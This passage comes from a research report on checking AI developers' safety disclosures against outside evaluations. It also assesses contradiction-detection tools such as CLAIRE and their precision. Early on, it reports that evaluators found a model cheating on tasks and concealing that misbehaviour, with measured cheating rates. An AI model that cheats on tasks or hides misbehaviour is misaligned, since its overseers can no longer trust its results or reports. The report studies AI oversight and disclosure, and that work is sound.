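| Time horizon | Three estimates, none robust | No estimates, not robust |
| Reasons for the judgement on AI research | OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Other results and incident reports from OpenAI |
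| OpenAI's control over publication | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's summary is fairly honest, since it keeps METR's most important caveat and links to the post. Leaving out the three estimates is defensible because METR did not trust them, but without the numbers, readers can't tell that the uncertainty spans a factor of more than 20.

OpenAI also put its own explanation in the middle of the summary, suggesting that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. METR did not offer this explanation, and it described some of the behaviour more critically, as "concealing misbehavior". OpenAI introduced the explanation with "We believe", so a careful reader can separate it from METR's findings, but an automated summary might not.

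METR's conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and the more severe Critical. It states in the card that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches High. METR concluded only that Sol does not meet the Critical threshold, which is compatible with OpenAI's rating but does not confirm it.

The most serious omission concerns METR's independence. METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's report on the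 earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the same notice.

Neither METR's post nor OpenAI's summary of it says when METR got access or how long it had for testing. The post's date shows that METR had access before OpenAI's July 9 card, but not how long before. These details matter because a short test can miss abilities that a longer one would find, and because the access date shows whether the results could have influenced the release. Google, for example, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after launch, too late for AISI's results to influence the release.

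OpenAI's accounts of other testers' work need the same checks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version of Sol. OpenAI listed the scores of the "strongest reported configurations", so a given score may not come from the released model, as with some of Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

The cheating rates OpenAI attributes to AISI may not match those AISI published. OpenAI wrote in the card that AISI had found attempted cheating in 12% of samples for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. If AISI's published ranking covers GPT-5.5, a rate of 15% would put that model first, above GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI may have used different samples or counted cheating differently in the two analyses, or OpenAI may have made a mistake. A checker should ask AISI before calling the mismatch an error.

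Reported scores for GPT-5.5 on AISI's hacking tasks also differ. Digital Today, citing another news outlet, reported that the model scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks in AISI's April evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 85.0% on AISI's expert-level tasks. "Hardest" and "expert-level" might mean the same tasks, but neither account establishes this. The April figure is also third-hand, so the gap is only a reason to look for AISI's original report.

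Some apparent errors come from rounding. OpenAI wrote that Sol had succeeded on 12% of the medium challenges set by Irregular, a security company, but the counts under the chart are 10 out of 77, or 12.99%. This percentage and the others in the passage all match their counts if they were rounded down, so the difference isn't worth reporting as a contradiction.

A model card may name an outside organisation that didn't run any of the tests. The Future of Life Institute's notes on 2025 models record that Anthropic developed some of its virology tasks with SecureBio and other organisations, and that xAI used AISI's Inspect software to test Grok 4's hacking skills. An outsider's tasks or software can improve a test, but it is still the developer's own test if the developer runs it. Someone searching a card for "AISI" could easily mistake a test that used AISI's software for one that AISI ran.

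### How often published scores are comparable

The cases above are unusual because the evaluators published so much about their methods. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other public sources to measure how often readers have the information they need. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results.

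They first looked for the settings needed to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which take many steps with tools, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The database had neither the plan nor the limits for any agent test, so a checker could not have filled in the computing budget for those tests.

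For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied 0.0%. The comparison is fair in that it covers the same models and tests. But a setting could be missing from the database because nobody extracted it from a long PDF, so the zero doesn't prove that developers never publish these details.

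Checkers often have nothing to compare, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Among the pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The share was much higher, 94 of 181 (51.9%), among groups of results for which different organisations had reported the same metric. The second figure is more relevant to cross-checking, but it comes from a small group that may not be typical, so it doesn't show that half of all published scores are in dispute.

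Reuel and colleagues also applied the 5% threshold to every benchmark without allowing for sampling error. On a test with 41 problems, two or three answers can cross it, while a 3% difference on a test with thousands of questions could be real and go unnoticed. Their system therefore lists differences in settings next to the scores, where it has them, and leaves the judgement to the reader.

The paper's abstract and main text differ slightly on two figures. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843 and the main text gives it as 101,955, which can't both be right for the same version of the database. The abstract also mentions 10 interviews, while the main text mentions 12 interviewees. Both could be correct if some interviews included more than one person.

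Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticised OpenAI's Astra scores in Fortune, both helped write the paper, so their comments aren't independent of its findings.

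## How an AI system searches public sources for contradictions

Most of the discrepancies described so far came to light because a person read two documents closely. An AI tool can read many more documents, and a large language model can compare sentences that express the same fact in different words. A tool for this job needs to carry out eight steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A typical failure |
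|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect and archive | Web addresses and search results | Dated copies of each file | The tool saves only the latest version |
| 2. Split into atomic claims | The text of one copy | Short statements of one fact each | The tool drops a qualification |
| 3. Record the details | Atomic claims | A row with model, version, date, value, conditions and source | The tool guesses a missing detail |
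| 4. Resolve names | The names in the rows | One identifier for each model version | Two models get the same identifier |
| 5. Retrieve | One claim | A short list of passages that may conflict with it | The conflicting passage uses different words |
| 6. Classify | The claim and the passages | "Supports", "refutes" or "not enough information" | The tool treats a change in test conditions as a conflict |
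| 7. Rank | All the refuted claims | An ordered list of flags | Trivial conflicts come first |
| 8. Show the evidence | One flag | The conflicting passages, with links | The passages don't support the flag |

Mistakes carry over from one step to the next, so an error in splitting or naming can look like a contradiction by the end.

### A formal definition

The clearest definition of the task comes from research on Wikipedia at Stanford University. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, call it corpus-level inconsistency detection, or CLID. A corpus is a collection of documents. If C is the corpus and f is an atomic claim from one of its documents, then:

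- CLID(C, f) = True if C contains some set of documents E for which NLI(E, f) = Refutes.
- CLID(C, f) = False otherwise.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. A claim is inconsistent if anything else in the collection refutes it.

E is a set because refuting a claim sometimes takes two passages. In one of the Stanford examples, a Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article places the sentence on a seal impression from a particular tomb, and a third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when combined.

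If one document dates an event to February and another dates it to May, the definition counts both claims as inconsistent, even if one is true. It doesn't identify which claim is wrong.

CLID is harder than fact verification, in which a system looks for evidence for or against a claim. Fact verification normally assumes that the corpus is consistent, so the system can stop at the first passage that settles the question. Semnani and colleagues give the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who was born in 1492 and received a title in 1515. A fact-verification system could find a passage confirming the 1515 date and call the claim supported. But a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the title to 1492, and a system will find that error only if it keeps searching after the first confirmation.

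One refuting passage is enough to answer "True", but "False" requires that nothing in the corpus refutes the claim. Nobody can check that exhaustively, since even 100 documents can form more than 10^30 sets. In practice, "no contradiction" means that the tool didn't find one in the documents it had collected. Annotators for the Stanford team's test set looked at an average of 21 passages before they labelled a claim consistent, and the researchers still don't treat that label as proof.

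### Turning documents into comparable claims

Semnani and colleagues searched a frozen copy of Wikipedia from November 1, 2024, so that later edits couldn't affect their results. Nobody maintains a frozen copy of all model cards, launch posts and press reports, so a cross-checking tool has to make its own. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments is a good example to follow. AGORA labels the copy unofficial, gives the date of collection, warns that footnotes and tables may be missing, and directs readers to the original.

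Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) went through several versions under the same title. In the April 16 version, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the model Google had released on March 25. By the May 9 version, Google had given that name to a newer model, as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)", and renamed the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google explained the renaming in a footnote, without which the change could cause serious confusion.

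Both versions give a score for how often the March model broke Google's rules on harmful text, compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tool should store the two claims roughly like this:

| Field | April claim | May claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the card | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25) |
| Version after resolving names | March 25 model | March 25 model |
| Measure | Change in violations for text | Change in violations for text |
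| Value | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Conditions | Google's original automated test | Google's revised automated test |
| Source and date | Model card, April 16, 2025 | Model card, May 9, 2025 |

Without the footnote, a tool that matched on names would pair the April score with the newer model's May score of −8.6% and report a conflict, even though the scores belong to different models. It could also miss the correct pair, because the names don't match. The same problem occurs when a provider moves an alias from one model to the next.

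Even after resolving the names, the tool would wrongly flag −3.6% and −7.0% as a contradiction if it ignored the test conditions. Google wrote in the May card that it had improved its tests, including the automated grader, and that the new results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Three of the five safety scores for the March model changed between the two versions, and the other two match after rounding. A tool that stored only names and values would therefore raise three false flags from this pair of files.

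A person may still want to review these scores. Under the revised tests, the March model's reported improvement on harmful text grew, but its improvement on images shrank from 4.2% to 0.8%, and its improvement in following instructions safely fell from 12.6% to 4.3%. These differences are a reason to ask Google what it changed, but they don't show that either card is false.

Splitting can also remove a sentence's most important detail. TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after the model's release. A careless split produces the claim "Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute", which is true but leaves out the timing.

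The Stanford project gives some idea of how common extraction errors are among flags. Semnani and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split 10,000 passages into 89,300 claims, then filtered these to the 1,880 most likely to be inconsistent. Annotators kept only the 955 that faithfully reflected their source paragraphs. The error rate across all 89,300 claims was probably lower, because a garbled claim is more likely than an accurate one to conflict with the rest of Wikipedia and so to pass the filter. The same would happen in a tool for model cards, so it should store the original sentence alongside each claim.

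### How CLAIRE alternates between searching and checking

For each claim, a tool first has to retrieve a few promising passages to compare it with, because a collection of 10,000 claims contains about 50 million pairs, too many for a language model to read. The usual method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The tool then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's.

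One search often isn't enough, because the right search terms may depend on what earlier searches find. CLAIRE, the Stanford team's system, therefore alternates between searching and checking. It follows a design called ReAct, in which a language model reasons about what it has found, chooses an action such as a new search, and then reasons again using the result. In the team's experiments, CLAIRE could take up to 10 steps and got 15 passages from each search. A second program sorted the search results by relevance.

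CLAIRE searches for relevant passages and proposes a judgement, and a person makes the final decision. The researchers divided the work this way because people in their early studies were generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggled to find the right passages.

CLAIRE has two further actions for cases where the retrieved passages are confusing:

- **Clarify** separates things with similar names. CLAIRE retrieves more information about each one and writes a short summary of the differences.
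- **Explain** gives background on a technical term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. The language model writes this from what it already knows, without a search.

For model cards, "clarify" is probably more useful than "explain", which is riskier because a language model's training data ends at some date, and developers often rename and replace their products. A model trained before May 2025 would have no data showing that the meaning of "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" had changed.

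Semnani and colleagues compared CLAIRE with two simpler systems that retrieve passages and then judge them. One judges all the passages together, while the other judges each passage separately and so can't combine two passages to find a contradiction like the one about the Egyptian sentence. CLAIRE did slightly better than both at telling consistent claims from inconsistent ones.

### Classifying, ranking and showing the evidence

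All the systems in the Stanford tests often confused different people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also flagged differences that were acceptable in context, such as rounded numbers, translated titles, and facts about different periods. It sometimes mistook a difference of opinion for a contradiction. In the researchers' example, "Alice believes Earth is flat" doesn't conflict with "Bob believes Earth is round".

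Many statements in disputes about AI companies report what one party said. "OpenAI says that it complied with its framework" and "The Midas Project says that OpenAI didn't" are both true as reports. The tool should record the speaker as part of each claim and flag a conflict only between the underlying claims about OpenAI's conduct.

The system needs to treat dates with similar care. In August 2025, Nolan wrote that Google had promised in May to publish a longer technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan had already reported that promise on April 17. A classifier could easily mark one article as refuting the other, but Google made the promise more than once, including in the May 9 model card.

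CLAIRE gives each claim an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, so users can start with the highest scores. How well this ranking works depends on the underlying language model. When the Stanford team used OpenAI's o3-mini, most scores bunched near 0 or 1, which makes it hard to choose among the many high-scoring flags. The score also measures only confidence that a conflict exists, not how important the conflict is. A wrong date in a news story could score 0.98, while a possible mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model could score 0.6. A tool for cross-checking model cards should also rank by importance.

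The final step is to show a person why the tool raised the flag. The Stanford team gave the annotators of its test set two arguments written by a language model, one that the claim was inconsistent and one that it was consistent. This is a good safeguard because a tired reader might accept a bad flag after seeing a single confident explanation.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues at American Express point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) that even a correct flag is of little help if the tool shows the wrong sentences, because the reader can't verify it. They measure this in two main ways. Evidence precision is the share of the displayed sentences that belong to the inconsistency, and evidence recall is the share of the inconsistency's sentences that the tool displayed. Suppose two sentences in a system card conflict. A tool that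 shows both along with eight irrelevant ones has 100% recall but only 20% precision. If it shows only one of the two, it has 100% precision and 50% recall.

Their own method, redact-and-retry, has a language model list the inconsistent sentences in a document. A program deletes those sentences, and the model reads the shortened document again. This repeats until the model finds nothing more, and a last call to the model filters the combined list. The method extracted evidence of inconsistency better than the other prompting methods they tried, but it wasn't clearly better at deciding whether a document was inconsistent. It could help to find conflicts within one card, like the "low" and "very low" risk ratings that Anthropic had to correct. But the test documents averaged about 38 sentences, so the results may not hold for a 300-page system card.

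### Lateness and omissions need a rule and a calendar

A late model card doesn't have to contradict anything. Google's launch announcement of March 25 and its card of April 16 could both be accurate in every sentence, and a tool that only compared their texts would find nothing wrong. To flag lateness or omission, the tool needs a rule that gives the number of days allowed:

- **Late:** the disclosure lag is greater than the number of days allowed.
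- **Missing:** the tool has found no qualifying document, and more than that number of days have passed since the release.

The deadline has to come from a law or a promise. California's SB 53 allows zero days of delay, while the Seoul commitments set no deadline. Some promises depend on an event. In the April card, Google promised a detailed technical report after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available, so the tool would first have to find out when that happened. Google also described a report on dangerous capabilities in that card as "coming soon", which is too vague for any program to turn into a deadline.

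The tool also needs the correct publication dates for its calendar. The May 9 version of the Gemini card gives the date of that update but not the date the card was first published. A tool that took May 9 as the publication date would calculate a lag of 45 days instead of 22. Google DeepMind's list of model cards could cause the same mistake because it gives the date each card was "updated", such as February 19, 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

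Omissions are harder to detect than lateness because the tool has to know what should be there and search for it thoroughly. Sometimes, though, a person has already said that something is missing, and the tool can check that claim. For example, it could compare xAI's model card with TIME's mistaken statement that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4.

### The misdated summit

TIME's article about the parliamentarians' letter to Google contains another mistake that makes a good test of the whole procedure. It dates the summit at which companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to February 2024, and so does Nolan's article for Fortune on the same day. An agent like CLAIRE could check TIME's date as follows:

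1. It searches for an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in 2024 and finds Nolan's article, which supports February. A fact-verification system might stop here.
2. Both articles describe the summit without giving its full name, so the agent uses "clarify" to identify it as the AI Seoul Summit.
3. It searches for that name and finds UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an event page that gives the dates as 21 and 22 May.
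4. It classifies the page as refuting TIME's claim, gives the claim a high score, and shows both passages to a person.

After finding the conflict, the agent has to work out which date is right. Counting sources would give the wrong answer, because four give February 2024 and only two contradict it. Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK* repeats the February date, as does Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, which summarises Nolan's article. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) agrees with the British page.

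Majority voting works when sources make their mistakes independently. If each outlet gets a date wrong one time in ten, the chance that four independent outlets all get it wrong is one in 10,000, and the chance that they all give the same wrong month is even smaller. But if three of them copied the date from the first, the chance that all four are wrong is one in ten.

TIME and Fortune probably weren't independent on this point. They published the same unusual error on the same day in very similar wording. They also made the same mistake about what the promise to "publicly report" covers. One article may have drawn on the other, or both may have used the same briefing. TIME had seen the letter before publication, so it may have been first, but that is a guess.

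PauseAI UK gives only the year of the summit in the letter, so the letter isn't the source of the error. The error may have come from the UK government's page for the commitments, which was first published on 21 May 2024 and last updated on 7 February 2025. Someone may have combined the month of the update with the year of the summit, but there is no direct evidence of this. Even without knowing where the error came from, a tool can count the four articles as one source until it has evidence that they are independent.

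The source in the best position to know should get the most weight. The UK government co-hosted the summit, so its page should outrank any number of news articles on the date. But the page uses the future tense ("will co-host"), so it proves only what the government had planned. The Australian page, dated 24 May, records that ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration on 21 May and that ministers signed a second statement the next day. Its text of the declaration came from the British government's website, so the two pages aren't fully independent, but Australia took part in the summit and knew firsthand when it happened.

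Without explicit rules for weighing sources, a language model may favor a claim because it is repeated. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, using made-up sources so that the reputations of real ones wouldn't affect the results. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible sources could reverse that preference. Schuster's remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Because the remedy doesn't fully solve the problem, it seems safer to group copied articles before giving them to the language model.

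### Six pages or eight?

TIME and Fortune disagree about the length of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. TIME reports eight pages, and Howays repeats that number in its rewrite of TIME's story. Fortune reports six pages in two articles, and Briefly repeats that number. Counting every article would give six pages a three-to-two majority, but each figure has only one independent source, because Howays and Briefly copied theirs and Nolan co-wrote the first Fortune article and wrote the second.

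The card itself can show which outlet was right. A copy of the April 16 version on an unrelated website has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME was right if the copy is complete and unaltered. The last page has only the end of a sentence and a short list of safety measures, so Fortune's reporters may have left out that page and the cover, though this is also a guess. Google has since replaced the file at its own address with a longer one. A careful checker would compare the copy with the Internet Archive's capture from April 17.

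An article can also be independent on one claim but not on another. Fortune's page count of six came from its own reporting in April, but its date for the summit probably came from the same source as TIME's. A tool should therefore group sources separately for each claim instead of labeling whole outlets as independent or copied.

A source's authority also depends on the claim. The British government is the best source for the date of its summit, but it has no special knowledge of how long Google's card was. Developers are harder to rank because they know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from a favourable account. If a tool always ranked the developer first, it would accept the developer's score whenever an outside evaluator reported a different one. When scores conflict, the tool should show both with their test conditions, without choosing between them.

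## How accurately AI tools find contradictions

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole process, from collecting the documents to showing a person the conflicting passages. A limited search in October 2026 found no tool that compares developers' documents with outside sources and had been tried on known cases, such as those involving Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 or Grok 4. The available evidence comes from tools that do part of this work, or similar work with other documents.

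### Finding companies' disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how well an AI agent and human researchers find what companies disclose. The index rates companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes a change log or names the outside bodies that tested its model before release. Seven companies sent in their own reports. For six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched public documents separately. The agent could run up to 10 web searches per indicator and read PDF files such as model cards. Team members then recorded, for each indicator, whether the researchers and the agent had found equivalent information or one had found more.

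| Subject (number of indicators) | Agent missed something the researchers found | Agent found something the researchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, computing power and other inputs (34) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model, its risks and its release (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use and effects after release (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All subjects (100) | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The numbers are averages per company. The agent's extra indicators outnumbered the ones it missed for five of the six companies, and for Alibaba there were 16 of each. The agent ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the six companies, but Anthropic's figures (9 missed, 13 extra) are close to the average.

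The agent did worst on training data and other inputs. Wan and colleagues think this is because that information is usually deep inside a few documents, whereas information about a model's use is spread thinly across many pages. If they're right, the agent may also struggle with cross-checking, which can depend on details inside longer documents, such as OpenAI's passage about the two o1 checkpoints and Google's footnote about renaming Gemini 2.5 Pro.

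The comparison counts what each side missed, but not how many of the agent's findings were irrelevant. The researchers' mistakes were mainly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took expert knowledge to tell the difference. The team therefore reviewed every item by hand, and no AI system proposed or set any of the published scores. The figures for missed information are also relative, because they exclude anything that both sides missed.

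The agent also didn't compare sources. The index credits only official disclosures, so the agent searched only the companies' own pages. It would not have seen METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol or Fortune's articles about Google.

Agents can also fail before they read anything. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested how well agents could find dark patterns, or designs that manipulate users, on the web portals where Californians can request their personal information from data brokers. The agents completed 81% of the workflows, and timeouts and verification steps caused some of the failures. The paper recommends using such agents for a first pass that decides what people should look at. A cross-checking agent that hits the same obstacles could report a model card as missing when it had only failed to open the page, so it should record "could not open" and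 "not found" as different results.

### Scoring model cards for completeness

*AI Transparency Atlas* describes a pipeline that automatically scores a model's documentation. For each topic in a template, such as jailbreaks or child safety, a program searches the web and gives the results to three language models. Each of the three labels the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the program keeps the majority label. It then combines the labels into a weighted score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

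The paper reports no comparison with human scores. The researchers say they "validated" the pipeline, by which they mean they ran it on many kinds of model. That shows the pipeline can handle different documents, but not that its scores are right. Agreement among the three language models isn't strong evidence of accuracy either, since all three read the same search results. If the search misses a document, they will probably all answer "absent".

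xAI's scores show why a human check would help. The company gets about 80% in the *Atlas* and 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. Both could be right, because the index has 34 indicators on training inputs, where xAI scored at most 3, while the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. The index also rated an older model, Grok 3. But without human scores for the same documents, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from mistakes by the pipeline.

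An accurate completeness score still wouldn't reveal a contradiction, because a detailed but false account of a safety test would get full marks. The weights suit a different purpose too. A model's release date is worth 0.5% of the total and its version 2%, though a cross-checker needs these two facts before any others. (The paper would itself benefit from a cross-check, since the text gives the number of topics as 23 and the table lists 36.)

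A language model's ratings agreed poorly with people's in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), which used the model to rate how closely pairs of AI safety policy documents matched on a list of topics. The human raters mostly agreed with one another, but the model's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a 5-point scale, enough to turn a weak match into a strong one.

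### CLAIRE's results on Wikipedia

The best evidence on how many flagged contradictions are real comes from Semnani and colleagues. They ran CLAIRE, their system that alternates between searching and checking, on 700 claims drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44 claims, and people confirmed 23 of them, a precision of 52%. Because there were so few flags, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 38% to 66%.

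This sample can't be used to measure CLAIRE's recall, because CLAIRE may have missed inconsistencies among the claims it didn't flag. The researchers therefore treat 3.3% (23 of 700) as the minimum share of Wikipedia's facts that conflict with something else on the site.

The researchers compared CLAIRE with other systems using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would get 50%, and a perfect system would get 100%. CLAIRE did best on the 478 test claims, with 75.1%, so it would put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The two simpler systems got 73.0% and 72.2%.

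CLAIRE also labelled 69.3% of the test claims correctly. That is only 10.3 percentage points better than a program that always answered "consistent", because 59.0% of the claims were consistent.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers' filter for likely inconsistencies had removed the easy cases. But it was also easier in one way, because the people who labelled the claims could see CLAIRE's search results. If CLAIRE overlooked a contradictory passage, they might have overlooked it too and labelled the claim consistent. The test would then have counted CLAIRE's mistake as a correct answer.

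The types of error also differ from those in disputes about AI models. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of the 331 confirmed inconsistencies, and many of these were off-by-one errors, often in a year. Only 7.9% involved dates, durations or the order of events, and 6.0% the identity of a person, organisation or place. Conflicts over which checkpoint a developer tested would mostly fall into these two smaller groups, so CLAIRE's overall score is weak evidence of how well it would find them.

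The researchers also tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and every article came from a pool that the researchers knew to contain several inconsistencies. Editors working through ordinary articles would spend more time rejecting false flags.

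All of these results come from models of the GPT-4o era, which are now several generations old. The main experiments used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the others used OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1. Today's models may well do better, but that needs testing, because a newer model didn't always help. On the validation set, a separate group of claims for tuning the systems, CLAIRE's AUROC was 80.9% with GPT-4o and 68.1% with the newer o3-mini, although its accuracy was almost the same with both.

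### Newer tests

Some later studies cover single steps of the checking process. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues published a test of ways to find inconsistencies within one document, but they still used GPT-4o and a Llama model. About half of their 891 documents contained an inconsistency, a far higher proportion than a checker would encounter in practice.

Their paper includes a useful identity for judging a tool that must both detect an inconsistency and show the evidence:

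share of inconsistent documents with all the evidence shown = share detected × share of those detected with all the evidence shown

If a tool detects 80% of the inconsistent documents and shows all the conflicting sentences in 75% of those, its recall is 80%, but a reader can fully verify the inconsistency in only 60% of the inconsistent documents.

*ConflictScore* (June 2026) introduced a test called ConflictBench. A system receives a claim and a list of documents, and must decide whether at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. This is very close to the classification step in cross-checking, but the test doesn't measure whether the system could have found the documents itself.

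*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests whether search programs still retrieve the relevant passages when a language model has rewritten documents to contradict facts that models probably learned in training. Programs that match words performed differently from programs that match meanings, so a cross-checking tool might benefit from using both.

### Errors in model-written cards

A tool also needs to copy facts from a document into a structured record without changing them. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested a very similar task in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. Their first tool instructs Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to rearrange an existing model card under standard headings without adding anything. They ran it on 48 cards from Hugging Face and checked the output by hand against a list of every statement in the original.

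They found hallucinated content, meaning anything the tool had invented or misread, in 147 of 1,440 fields, or 10.2%. (Their table lists 32 fields per card, which would make 1,536 fields and a rate of 9.6%.) The rate varied a lot by field:

| Field | Cards with hallucinated content, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Intended users | 15 (31.2%) |
| Ethical considerations | 15 (31.2%) |
| Developer | 8 (16.7%) |
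| Evaluation datasets | 8 (16.7%) |
| Model date | 5 (10.4%) |
| Performance measures | 5 (10.4%) |
| Model version | 4 (8.3%) |
| Citation | 0 (0.0%) |

The tool often added groups of intended users that the original card didn't mention, such as businesses and educators. Toma and colleagues consider most of the errors vague and easy to correct. Their view is reasonable for someone tidying a card, but date and version errors are more serious for a cross-checker, who uses those fields to decide which documents to compare. Between five and nine of the 48 cards had an error in the date, the version or both.

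Omissions were a smaller problem for most cards. The tool kept 93.8% of the statements in the median card, but only 47.9% in the worst case. It often dropped explanations of why a developer had done something. Google's footnote about the renamed Gemini models is an explanation of this kind.

Splitting text into single facts seems more reliable. Toma and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to break each card into a checklist, with a median of 69 items. Two researchers then corrected the checklists in three rounds, changing only about 3% of the text on average.

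A second tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a new card from a model's files and papers. The evidence for this tool's accuracy is weaker. A jury of language models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro itself found no errors in 26 of the 48 new cards, but no person checked those verdicts. People did check a similar jury's work on the first tool. That jury flagged 38 sections as containing misplaced material, and people agreed on 28, a precision of 74%.

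The second jury also found conflicts in the developers' own files. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, the associated paper describes audio input with 80 frequency channels, while the configuration file specifies 128. For the language model BLOOM, the configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper gives 250,680. So language models can notice real mismatches between sources, but these two are not necessarily contradictions. The Whisper paper may describe an earlier version of the model, and the two BLOOM figures may count slightly different things.

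### Why most flags can be false

A tool with a low error rate can still produce mostly false flags if real inconsistencies are rare. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 claims, of which 30 are inconsistent. This 3% rate is close to the minimum for Wikipedia. If the tool's recall is 80%, it flags 24 of the 30. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 49 of the 970 consistent claims. A person has to review about 73 flags, two-thirds of which are false.

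In general, if b is the share of claims that are inconsistent, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | about 49 | 33% |
| 3.1% | 24 | about 30 | 44% |
| 1% | 24 | about 10 | 71% |

The middle row uses a false-positive rate estimated from a random sample, in which CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of about 677 consistent claims. Every row uses an assumed recall of 80%, because nobody has measured CLAIRE's recall on a random sample.

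Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than finding the remaining inconsistencies does. With a 5% false-alarm rate, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 33% to 38%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would more than double precision. Developers should therefore probably work first on matching names, dates and test conditions, because mistakes there cause many false flags at once.

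Another solution is to check fewer claims. Suppose that 15 of the 30 inconsistencies are among 100 claims about dates, versions and outside tests. With the same recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, a tool that checked only those 100 would produce 12 true flags and about 4 false ones, for a precision of 74%. But it would miss the other 15 inconsistencies. That may be acceptable if the claims it skips are mostly unimportant.

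Nobody has measured the base rate for claims about AI models, so these numbers are only illustrative. The rate could be much higher than 3% for a disputed launch and much lower for a routine one.

### A test on the known episodes

The episodes already documented by reporters and researchers could provide a direct test. A tool would get a fixed set of documents for each episode, with the live web switched off, and would have to list any discrepancies and show the passages behind them. The set should include differences that only look like contradictions, because a tool that flagged every difference would otherwise get a perfect score. Some possible items are:

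| Documents supplied | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, everything up to April 10, 2025 | No model card, 16 days after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, everything up to April 20, 2025 | First card published 22 days after release |
| o1 system card and launch post | OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint |
| Grok 4 card and TIME's article of August 29, 2025 | The article is wrong that no safety report existed |
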